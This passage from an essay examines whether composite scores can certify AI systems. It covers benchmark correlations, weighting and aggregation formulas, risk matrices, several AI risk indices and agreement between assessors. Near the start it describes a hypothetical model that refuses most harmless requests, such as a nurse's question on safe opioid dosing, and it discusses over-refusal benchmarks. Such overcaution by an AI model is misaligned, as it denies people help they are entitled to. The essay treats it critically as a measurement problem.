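| Average | 70 | 70 |

E refuses almost everything that sounds dangerous, including four-fifths of the harmless requests. A nurse who asks it about the maximum safe dose of an opioid may get no answer. F is more helpful to the nurse but complies with many more harmful requests. A hospital and an operator of a public chatbot could reasonably choose different systems, and the average of 70 doesn't help either of them decide.

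Equal weighting also double counts refusal strictness, because three of the eight benchmarks in the study reward it and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, penalises it. If a developer makes its model stricter and gains 10 points on each of the three but loses 25 on OR-Bench-Hard, the average still rises by 0.6 points.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests earns points, raises the mean correlation among the three refusal benchmarks they tested from −0.18 to 0.78. But the average with reversed scores measures strictness, which is not the same as safety. E would score 90 on it and F about 57, although a hospital might well prefer F. High correlation can show that the parts of an index measure one thing, but the certifier still has to decide whether more of that thing is good.

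### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

The third study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), tested a wider range of benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They excluded eight that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings and analysed the other 48.

The researchers adapted two old ideas from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires tests of the same property to rank models in a similar order, and discriminant validity requires tests of different properties to agree less. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared the rankings within and between groups.

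Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlations between them were often near zero or negative. Scores for refusal and over-refusal were strongly opposed, as in the 192-model study. This opposition is the best-supported finding because two teams reached it with different sets of models, although some of their test material overlaps.

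The two studies seem to differ on refusal. The August study found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely, while the September study found that refusal benchmarks in general agree poorly. Test format may explain some of this difference. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both use a language model to grade free-form answers. Desai and colleagues also included other formats and found that a multiple-choice refusal benchmark gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-form refusal tests. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (standardised effects of 0.275 and 0.138).

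A single benchmark can also be mislabeled. BBQ is a common test of social bias, and often the only one that companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. If a certifier used BBQ accuracy as its fairness indicator, a developer could raise its score by building a more capable model that was no fairer.

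Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Bias may consist of several uncorrelated things, in which case good tests of each would disagree. Neither their study nor the 192-model study compared developers, so both are evidence about what a total score contains, not about whether it favours any developer. Only the HarmBench audit tests for such favouritism, and only for one pair of companies.

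### Can an average still support a certificate?

Stewart and colleagues concede that a composite "can still rank overall safety, and for some purposes that is enough". A funder who wants to know whether models are improving from year to year may need only an average. A buyer with 80 candidates could use one to choose ten for closer study.

Desai and colleagues offer a stronger defence with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five distinct signs that need not be correlated, so it is a formative index, like the invented standard. The three studies refute the reading of the total as a measure of one attribute, but none refutes an index whose designers add up different things on purpose and say so.

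Neither defence is enough for certification, because a ranking can be correct whether all the systems in it are fit for the hospital's purpose or none are. A certifier also has to justify the rate at which one behaviour makes up for another. In the equal-weight average for E and F, refusing one more harmful request in a hundred on one of the two refusal tests adds as much as answering one more harmless request in a hundred. A developer of medical software and a developer of a children's chatbot would set that rate differently, so a general certificate would be wrong for at least one of them.

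The Apgar defence would also need evidence that the total predicts outcomes. Without it, a certifier would do better to follow Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who want evaluators to report distinct abilities separately and to justify the weights in any combined score. The certificate could then state that a system met the bar for refusing harmful requests and, separately, the bar for answering harmless ones. An average could still appear beside these results as a rough guide.

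### Publishing results item by item

All of these analyses need item-level data, meaning a record of how each model did on each prompt. Stewart and colleagues used HELM's public records, and the other two teams released their own data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that everyone who publishes benchmark results should release item-level data by default, in a common format. It introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

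A total score can hide what a test is measuring, as one example from the repository shows. Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark is supposed to test simple deduction. For example, if sheep are afraid of mice and Jessica is a sheep, what is Jessica afraid of? Grouping 1,000 items by the pattern of models' successes and failures produced three clusters that matched the correct answers almost perfectly, with sheep in one, mouse or cat in another, and wolf in the third. Models differed partly in which animals they tended to name, so their scores reflected more than deduction.

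Publication also lets developers train on the items. The paper proposes holding some items back, restricting access to verified researchers, or delaying release. A certifier could give independent auditors the full results in confidence while keeping next year's items secret. Item-level data would also let it choose items with difficulty near the pass mark, which provide the most information about borderline systems.

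### Has anyone tested a governance index this way?

All three studies concern behavioural benchmarks, which score how a model responds to prompts. They are relevant to the invented standard's indicators for testing and safeguards, but hardly to those for monitoring or incident response. There appears to be no comparable test of an index that scores developers' governance.

The closest statistical work is on countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores governments on 38 indicators and includes a statistical audit of the index, covering missing data, coherence and robustness. The audit found the framework statistically coherent, but the ranks of countries in the middle were sensitive to the choice of weights, structure and aggregation method. It did not test whether two governments with equally responsible policies can expect the same score,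 and its results would not transfer to companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 AI developers against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, published all 780 individual scores with the reasons for each, so outsiders can examine them. They acknowledge that a company's written commitments may not reflect what it does.

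Stelling and colleagues' results allow a crude check of whether two safety indices agree. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in their assessment, while on AI Lab Watch, which covers a wider range of safety practices, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the indices measuring different dimensions. That is plausible, but it means that a buyer cannot treat "a good governance score" as one property, just as Desai and colleagues could not treat "bias" as one.

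*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of how openly they report on their models. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. This is evidence that the scoring is reliable, but not that it is invariant, meaning that it measures the same thing for every developer. Companies could respond to their first scores, often in long email exchanges and meetings, and the final scores were on average 9.71 points higher. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The increases may reflect real disclosures that the scorers had missed, but a company with more staff to answer emails could also gain more than an equally transparent company with fewer staff.

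There are too few AI developers to test statistically whether safety scores measure the same thing across them. If researchers split 12 or 13 developers into large and small, at least one group would have at most six members, fewer than the eight that Stewart and colleagues required. Such a test is more feasible for indices of ordinary businesses. If AIQA Global rated a few hundred insurers, it could check whether firms that already write reports for a strict financial regulator earn documentation points more easily than other firms that govern their AI equally well.

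## How do scaling, weights and aggregation decide who passes?

Even if every indicator worked the same way for every developer, whether systems A and B pass could still depend on how the standard's designers put the raw results on a common scale, how they weight each indicator and which formula they use to combine them. A passes under every choice considered below, while B, which is excellent at testing but has almost no incident response, passes under only some.

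### Scaling against other developers

Min-max scaling, the method that gives the worst result in the group 0 and the best 100, uses the formula

score = 100 × (raw − min) / (max − min)

Suppose developers' raw results on a test run from 20 to 80. A developer with a raw result of 60 gets a scaled score of 100 × (60 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 66.7. If a newcomer then gets a raw result of 100, the first developer's unchanged result scales to 100 × 40 / 80 = 50. If certification requires a scaled score of 60, the first developer would lose its certificate because a competitor did well.

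A newcomer can even reverse the order of two systems that were already there. If one system has a raw 80 on this test and a 50 on a second test with a fixed scale, and another has 50 and 95, the first system leads by 75 to 72.5 with equal weights. After the newcomer scores 100 on the first test, the first system trails by 62.5 to 66.25. Each raw point on the first test used to be worth 1.67 scaled points and is now worth 1.25, so that test now counts for less, although the official weights are still equal.

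Fixed bounds avoid both problems. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranks governments, uses them for only some of its indicators. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, scale the policy indicators between theoretical bounds of 0 and 22, but scale the indicators from outside sources, which carry 30% of the weight, against the best and worst countries in the sample. That does little harm in a ranking, where each country's position depends on the others anyway. If a certifier copied the method, the meaning of its pass mark would change whenever the sample did.

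### Three formulas and three sets of weights

With scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the three simplest ways to combine indicators are:

- Arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- Geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- Minimum: the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

This table applies them to A (72, 70, 71 and 71) and B (98, 95, 71 and 20), with the remaining weight split equally among the other three indicators.

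| Formula | Weight on incident response | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.25 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 71.0 | 60.8 |
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 71.0 | 81.2 |
| Geometric | 0.25 | 71.0 | 60.3 |
| Geometric | 0.4 | 71.0 | 48.4 |
| Geometric | 0.1 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Minimum | none | 70 | 20 |

At a pass mark of 70, A passes all seven times and B passes three times. B's arithmetic total is 88 − 68w, where w is the weight on incident response, so B fails if w exceeds 0.265. The standard's equal weight of 0.25 is just below that. If the designers had considered incident response slightly more important than the other indicators and given it a weight of 0.28, B would have failed.

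Any system with no score below 70, such as A, passes under every set of weights and all three formulas. A system with every score below 70 always fails. The weights matter only for systems with scores on both sides of 70, so a certifier can decide the other cases without defending its weights.

The formulas differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, a system with three perfect scores and a 0 for incident response would average 75 and pass. Under the geometric mean, it would need at least 24 for incident response. The geometric mean also changes how much one indicator can make up for another as the scores change. For B, an extra point of incident response raises the geometric mean about as much as 4.9 extra points of testing (98 / 20), while for A the two are worth almost the same. The minimum allows no compensation because it counts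 only the weakest score.

A geometric mean also becomes 0 if any score is 0, and min-max scaling gives the lowest scorer on each indicator a 0. When Adeleke and colleagues tried the geometric mean on countries, they added 50 to each score before combining them and subtracted 50 from the result. The same fix would raise B's result from 60.3 to 66.1, removing more than half of its penalty for being unbalanced.

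### What the formula assumes about harm

Designers can defend a formula by explaining how the controls prevent harm. Suppose each score is the percentage of dangerous problems that a control stops, a problem must get past all four controls to cause harm, and the controls fail independently. A lets through 0.28 × 0.30 × 0.29 × 0.29, or about 7 problems in 1,000. B lets through 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.29 × 0.80, or about 0.2 in 1,000. On these assumptions B is about 30 times safer than A, but the geometric mean gives B the lower score.

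Suppose instead that each control handles a different kind of problem. Some failures appear only after release, and only a good incident response can contain them. B lets through 80% of those failures, and its excellent testing does nothing to stop them. If those failures are the most harmful, the minimum score is the better guide.

Real controls probably lie between these cases, because they overlap but share blind spots. A team that fails to imagine a type of misuse will not test or monitor for it. The designers therefore need evidence about how incidents get past controls. The usual arguments for a formula, such as simplicity or a preference for balanced profiles, do not provide that evidence.

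### Arithmetic on ratings

So far we have assumed that equal differences in score are equal in size, so the step from 20 to 30 matches the step from 70 to 80. But many governance indicators begin as ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high", which form an ordinal scale: they have an order but no defined distances between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, follows the psychologist S. S. Stevens in holding that addition and multiplication are undefined on such a scale.

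The numbers assigned to ratings can change which developer scores higher. For example, one developer might be rated medium for both monitoring and incident response, and another high for monitoring and very low for incident response. If the five ratings from very low to very high are numbered 1 to 5, the first developer averages 3 and the second 2.5. Krisper also lists the numbering 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves the order equally well. Under that numbering, the first developer averages 4 and the second 4.5. The assessors' judgements are the same in both cases, and the words "medium" and "high" give no reason to prefer either numbering.

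Risk matrices have the same weakness. A risk matrix is a table with frequency ratings along one side, severity ratings along the other, and a priority such as low, medium or high in each cell. The mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

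Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, in which two fuel leaks are rated under an American military standard. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. The first therefore loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. Yet the standard's matrix would arguably rate the first leak medium and the second high, because both count as frequent and a single 10-pound spill looks more severe than a single ounce.

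Cox's most serious finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.9. A hazard with 0.45 on both gets two low ratings and the lowest priority. A hazard with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.8 gets one high rating and a medium priority. But the expected harm, frequency times severity, is 0.20 for the first and 0.08 for the second. Every pairing of a low-priority and a medium-priority hazard in this example is reversed in the same way, apart from ties at the boundary, so tossing a coin would do better. AI failures may well follow this pattern, with many trivial errors and a few disasters.

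Adding ratings can be defended if the designers fix the distance between steps on each scale. If each step on two scales meant a tenfold increase in the quantity it measures, adding the ratings would amount to multiplying the quantities, apart from rounding. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, roughly follows this approach when it adds ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Krisper objects that its categories are still ambiguous. One exposure rating covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, which leaves a gap. Krisper says that moving a borderline case down one safety class can halve the development effort.

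Better-defined categories would help with such cases, but designers would still have to choose where each category begins. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that no scientific method exists for setting the ranges in a matrix and that many engineers use the ones in their company's documents. Most of the papers examined also coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

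### Four indices for AI

Recent AI indices make these choices in different ways, and their published formulas are detailed enough to check.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers in the model risk team at the bank Barclays, proposes the Agency-Risk Index to decide how closely an organisation should supervise an AI agent. The index rates an agent from 0 to 3 on each of twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (keeping its memory between sessions). It divides each group's total by 12 and averages the three results. An index of up to 0.25 puts the agent in the lowest of four supervision tiers, and the other boundaries are 0.50 and 0.75.

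An agent with the maximum autonomy rating, which scales to 1, and zeros elsewhere gets (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, which puts it in the second-lowest tier. An agent with a raw rating of 1 on every dimension gets the same score. Higher scores mean more risk, so averaging lets low scores on two dimensions offset a dangerously high score on the third. Wang and colleagues justify equal weights by arguing that each dimension needs its own kind of oversight: authorisation controls for autonomy, behavioural monitoring for adaptability, and checks on stored memory for continuity. That is a good reason to set each kind of oversight from its own dimension's score, but it does not support averaging the scores.

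*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities. It multiplies a likelihood rating L by an impact rating I, converts the product to U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I), and combines U with five modifiers for the setting, including how sensitive it is and how much risk remains after safeguards. U has 35% of the weight by default, but organisations may change the weights.

The curve flattens as the product grows, which is the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues intend, because they want serious combinations to raise the score disproportionately. In their results for a general-purpose chatbot, raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. The curve also preserves the order of the products, so if the multiplication ranks two risks in the wrong order, the curve cannot correct it.

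The modifiers add points even when the hazard contributes none. For the same chatbot, vulnerabilities with a likelihood of 0 still score 0.438, and the highest score in the list is 0.770. With the default settings for a medical diagnostic assistant, a vulnerability with zero likelihood would score about 0.56, more than the chatbot's 0.543 for missing monitoring and audit trails. Some points may be reasonable, since the two groups rated 0 for likelihood had two and three recorded incidents. But a weighted sum adds the same number of points whether the possible harm is trivial or catastrophic.

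One modifier also combines opposite factors, rising both when the law demands more oversight of a system and when an organisation has documented, auditable processes. A developer could therefore get a higher risk score for being better governed.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents the **ProofAgent Index**, which comes from a company that sells AI evaluation. The index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, evidence of compliance, and governance. It combines the four scores with an equally weighted geometric mean, so strengths only partly offset weaknesses. An agent needs 65 to be rated "ready with caveats" and 85 to be rated "ready". Certain serious defects, such as a prohibited use, cap the score at 64.

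Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations, made from three AI models, two levels of preparation and two industries. He calculated each score from one set of adversarial tests and then used a separate set to decide whether the configuration passed or failed. Two of the results show what even a geometric mean can hide:

| | Healthcare agent, weak model | Finance agent, mid-sized model |
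| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour in tests | 52.04 | 96 |
| Instructions and tools | 92 | 72 |
| Compliance | 92 | 75 |
| Governance | 93 | 79 |
| Geometric mean | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Minimum | 52.04 | 72 |
| Result in the separate tests | Fail | Pass |

Both agents were rated "ready with caveats". The arithmetic mean would have been worse because it ranks the failing agent higher. In a larger set of tests covering both industries, well-prepared agents failed 52% of the time with the weak model and 0.5% of the time with the mid-sized model.

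Bousetouane reports that the index separated failures from passes with an AUC of 0.98. The AUC is the share of pairs of one failing and one passing configuration in which the failing one scored lower, with ties counting as half. The published scores reproduce that figure, with 31 correct pairs out of 32 and one tie. But the minimum ranks all 32 pairs correctly, and so does the behaviour score alone. Bousetouane reports an AUC of only 0.80 for behaviour alone, which does not match his table, where every failing configuration scored 52.04 or less for behaviour and every passing one scored 96 or more.

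He also credits the cap with raising the AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, but it cannot have done so, because every configuration with a blocking defect already scored below 57. Twelve configurations are too few to show that the minimum is the best formula in general, but these results give no reason to prefer the combined index to its behaviour score.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched RiskRubric in September 2025. The rating gives AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. In June 2026 the association announced a new version, with a platform planned for the third quarter. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) sets out new weights for the six parts of the score, called pillars. Security falls from 25% to 20%, reliability and privacy each fall from 20% to 16%, and transparency and safety each rise from 15% to 16%. The new version drops the reputation pillar,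 which had 5%, and adds one for excessive agency at 16%.

A model that scores 85 for reliability, security and privacy, 80 for reputation, and 60 for everything else would total 77.25 under the old weights and 73.0 under the new ones. If a buyer required 75, the change in weights alone would turn a pass into a fail.

The change may well be an improvement. Catteddu explains that the reputation pillar mixed a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour, and that the new pillar checks whether a system stays within its permitted scope, which matters more as agents become more autonomous. He does not explain why security should count for exactly 1.25 times as much as each other pillar. The new version will also adjust the scoring to the type of product, so an 80 for a model and an 80 for an agent may represent different bars. The association requires testing organisations to declare which version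 of the method they use. Certificates should also state the version and product type, or buyers will compare numbers from different formulas.

Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) combines impact and likelihood with the success rate of attacks on the system. The success rate has a firmer basis than a rating because it is a real quantity, so 20% is twice 10%. The method's independence is less clear, because Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reports that the chief executive of Tumeryk, one of the first companies to run the tests, helped to develop the updated scoring.

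### Testing whether the choices matter

None of these four publications recalculates its scores under a full range of alternative scalings, weights and formulas. Statisticians who build country indices do this routinely. An uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary across reasonable choices, and a sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the variation.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is the most detailed example in AI governance. It covers 135 countries and gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to civil society. The weights originated in an exercise where the first edition's team divided 100 points among the parts of the index. Civil society gets little weight partly because the data on it are less comparable across countries, and the team hopes to raise its weight when the data improve. The weights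 therefore reflect the quality of the evidence as well as the importance of each part.

For the audit, Adeleke and colleagues produced 47 alternative rankings. Forty-two came from combining seven scaling methods, three sets of weights (their own, equal and random) and two formulas, the arithmetic and geometric means. The other five used only the order of countries on each indicator or pillar. Changing the scaling method mattered least, as long as they kept the arithmetic mean. Changing the weights mattered more, and switching to the geometric mean changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights. The two means give different results when a country has zeros or very uneven scores, as many did.

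The top and bottom of the ranking hardly moved. Norway was first in every version that Adeleke and colleagues used for their published ranges. Countries in the middle moved more. China ranked 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranked 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. Even among versions that used linear scaling, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

These published ranges understate the uncertainty. Adeleke and colleagues based them only on versions that used linear scaling and the arithmetic mean, and then dropped each country's highest and lowest rank. They wanted the ranges to be consistent with the index's own assumptions. One of those assumptions is that strong policy should make up for a weak civil society, and the ranges leave out the versions needed to test it.

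Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent, but their main report thanks Daniela Benavente for a statistical review of the index, and she also co-authored the methodology. An AI certifier would do better to commission its audit from someone who had no part in the design.

Whether a system ranks 12th or 20th matters little to a hospital if both ranks pass. A certifier would therefore also need to calculate the share of reasonable versions of the index in which each system passes, such as seven out of seven for A and three out of seven for B. These shares depend on which versions the certifier includes, so it should choose them before it sees any scores. A system that passes in nearly all of them has a robust certificate, but if it passes in only half, its certification depends largely on which formula the certifier chose.

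### One number or a profile

If so much depends on the formula, a certifier could publish the separate scores and leave out the total. Economists and statisticians have long debated whether country indices should do the same.

Defenders of a single number point out that people have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hospital should buy a system. They add that a committee that chooses a system by looking at four separate scores has also weighted them, without writing the weights down. Bousetouane argues that technical teams have test results and governance teams have checklists, but the person who approves a release has no signal that connects them. Muhammad and colleagues complain that without numbers nobody can tell whether a chatbot that invents facts is more dangerous than a recommender system whose accuracy is drifting.

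Another advantage of published weights is that outsiders can inspect them. Simple arithmetic on published formulas and scores revealed the flaws in CORTEX and the ProofAgent Index. Nobody could check a purchasing committee's private impressions this way.

The economist Martin Ravallion called many such totals "mashup indices" because their producers are free to choose the ingredients and weights with little guidance from theory. He objected in particular that users rarely see what trade-offs the total implies. When the United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 to penalise uneven development, he calculated that the new formula also put a much lower value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones.

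Andrea Saltelli, an expert in sensitivity analysis, takes a middle position. He accepts that a composite index can draw attention to a neglected problem, but he wants its builders to show how much the result depends on their assumptions. The audit by Adeleke and colleagues draws on methods he helped develop.

Ravallion's objection is the stronger one for a certificate, because buyers need different trade-offs between testing and incident response, and between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A hospital with its own round-the-clock incident team could reasonably buy B, because the team can make up for the developer's weak incident response. A small clinic without such a team should probably buy A. Publishing the weights lets buyers see the trade-off, but it can still be wrong for some of them.

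A profile also has drawbacks. A clinic may lack the expertise to interpret four scores, and a vendor can advertise whichever is highest. A profile can be reported alongside a total, and Bousetouane insists that the separate scores stay visible next to it. The harder problem is that a certificate needs a rule for passing, which a profile does not provide.

### Floors

A floor, or minimum score on a single indicator, gives a profile such a rule while keeping some of the flexibility of a total. Suppose the invented standard requires an average of at least 70 and a score of at least 50 on every indicator. A passes and B fails. If B's developer raised its incident response score to 50, B would pass with an average of 78.5, because its high scores on other indicators would still offset the low one.

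A floor set as high as the pass mark would be too strict. Requiring 70 on every indicator means judging a system by its lowest score, which makes the result very sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose each of A's four scores contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The errors partly cancel in the average, so A has about a 75% chance of averaging at least 70. Its chance of reaching 70 on all four indicators is only about 15%. With floors of 50, scoring errors are very unlikely to make A fail an indicator, so its overall chance of passing stays at about 75%.

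Floors also suit ratings better than averages do. A rule that incident response must be rated at least "medium" uses only the order of the ratings, so it gives the same result whether the designers number them 1 to 5 or 1 to 16, whereas an average can change with the numbering. Assessors can still disagree about what deserves a "medium".

A floor works only if it covers the right indicator. The ProofAgent Index has many conditions that block a release, including one for insufficient capability, but the healthcare agent with the weak model triggered none of them. A floor of 60 for behaviour would have blocked its release, but a certifier would have to choose that number before seeing the results.

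Designers sometimes use a penalty where a floor would be more appropriate. The Global Index on Responsible AI reduces a country's total if its government uses AI systems that the index classes as an unacceptable risk. One such system lowers the total by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%. Adeleke and colleagues intend the penalty to stop good policy elsewhere from fully offsetting documented misuse. But a government with a total of 80 and ten such systems would still get 72, ahead of a government with 71 and none. That may be acceptable in a ranking, but a certificate that worked this way would let a developer make up for a prohibited practice with good documentation.

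A hard floor may also give developers below it no reward for improving until they reach it. Bousetouane's reports address this by giving two numbers, one with the cap, for the release decision, and one without it, to show progress.

Designers should base a floor on the harm it is meant to prevent and, where possible, express it in the original units. If incident response were scored from 0 for containing an incident in 102 hours to 100 for containing it in 2, A's score of 71 would mean 31 hours and B's 20 would mean 82. A hospital that can keep a service running by hand for two days needs a developer that can contain an incident within 48 hours. Only A meets that requirement, regardless of how much weight incident response has in the total or who else applies for a certificate.

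## Would two assessors give the same system the same score?

A rule that a developer must contain incidents within 48 hours leaves an assessor to decide when an incident began. One assessor might count from the first error in the logs, and another from when staff noticed it. If staff took 20 hours to notice the error and another 40 to contain the incident, the first assessor would count 60 hours and fail the developer, while the second would count 40 and pass it. Systems A and B are especially exposed to such differences because each passes by a single point.

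### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer. The clearest AI example is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examines eight commitments that 16 companies signed in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing for dangerous behaviour and protecting model weights. The paper turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion.

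Two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the best-known chance-corrected measure, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

After the discussions, the average company had credit for 53.3% of the indicators. Two assessors who gave credit at that rate without looking at the evidence would agree 0.533² + 0.467² = 50.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues report 75.6% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51. This is a rough estimate, because it uses the final scores in place of each assessor's own. Wang and colleagues call their result "substantial agreement", but on a widely used scale for kappa, "substantial" applies only to values above 0.6.

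Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every developer gets the same answer. If two assessors each give credit to a random 95% of developers, they agree 90.5% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The 89.4% agreement in the Foundation Model Transparency Index may therefore reflect easier indicators as well as better scoring. Kappa has the opposite weakness, because a few honest disagreements can push it close to 0 when almost every developer deserves credit. A certifier should therefore publish both raw agreement and kappa.

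For numerical scores, statisticians use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems:

ICC = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance between assessors + remaining error variance)

An ordinary correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between assessors, but the ICC counts it as disagreement. If one assessor always gives 6 points less than another, their scores correlate perfectly, even though system A gets 71 from one and 65 from the other.

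The ICC falls when the applicants resemble one another, even if the assessors are just as careful, like the reliability figure in the earlier example of established developers and newcomers. The standard error of measurement is more useful for a pass mark, because it is the typical distance between one assessment and the average of many independent assessments of the same system.

We can estimate this error roughly for the White House study. The 117 disagreements average 7.3 per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. If each disagreement was equally likely to favour either assessor, their totals for a company would typically differ by √7.3 × 3.3, or about 9 points. A single assessor's standard error would then be about 6 points (9 / √2). If one assessor was stricter every time, the totals would differ by 24 points on average. The team's discussions probably removed some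 of this error, but a certifier that sends only one assessor to each developer can't reduce it that way.

### Where disagreement comes from

Two assessors can give the same system different scores because they cover different topics, see different evidence, read the criteria differently or weight the results differently. Nobody has separated these causes for AI ratings, but economists have come close for ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance.

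Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of raters, was 0.55, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. A company in the top tenth at one agency could be below average at another.

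To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category and used regression to estimate how much weight the agency gave to each category. These estimates reproduced the original ratings closely enough to split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | Example | Share of disagreement |
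| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | One agency rates lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Weights | One agency gives labour practices more weight than another does | 6% |

The small share for weights is an average over many companies, so it does not rule out cases like B, where a slightly different weight reverses the verdict. The large share for measurement includes disagreement even on facts that anyone can look up. The agencies' scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board correlated at only 0.59.

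The measurement share combines differences in evidence, differences in how agencies interpret it, and differences that would disappear if every agency used the same indicators. For a certificate, we need to know how much assessors still disagree when they use the same indicators, weights and evidence.

A study of software security comes closer to answering this. Analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. They choose a value for each of eight metrics, and a fixed formula converts these into the score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, each of whom scored four security problems from written descriptions. Everyone who scored a given problem had the same description, metrics and formula.

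One of the problems was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page that runs whenever somebody visits. In the official examples, the visit counts as "user interaction", but only 58% of the users scored it that way. Their agreement was 0.02 on the study's scale, where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Another metric records whether a flaw affects components beyond the vulnerable one. Users split about 60 to 40 on it for each of the five flaws the researchers checked.

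One such choice can change a flaw's severity band. Suppose a flaw of the same kind is easy to exploit over the internet without an account, affects other components, and has a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. The CVSS formula gives it 6.1 if the assessor counts the visit as interaction and 7.2 otherwise. The "high" band starts at 7.0, so a company that repairs high-severity flaws first would treat this one as urgent only if the assessor didn't count the visit.

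Users also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two problems they had seen before, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. A small change in score can move a problem into another band, so these figures don't measure how far the scores moved.

Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws that experts had already called contentious, so their results probably overstate the inconsistency of routine scoring. But the flaws are common, and most of the users said they often rate similar ones. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, while users who consulted the official documents during assessments did better. About 30% of users had never read those documents. A certifier would therefore probably gain more by giving its assessors worked examples to use while scoring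 than by hiring more senior assessors.

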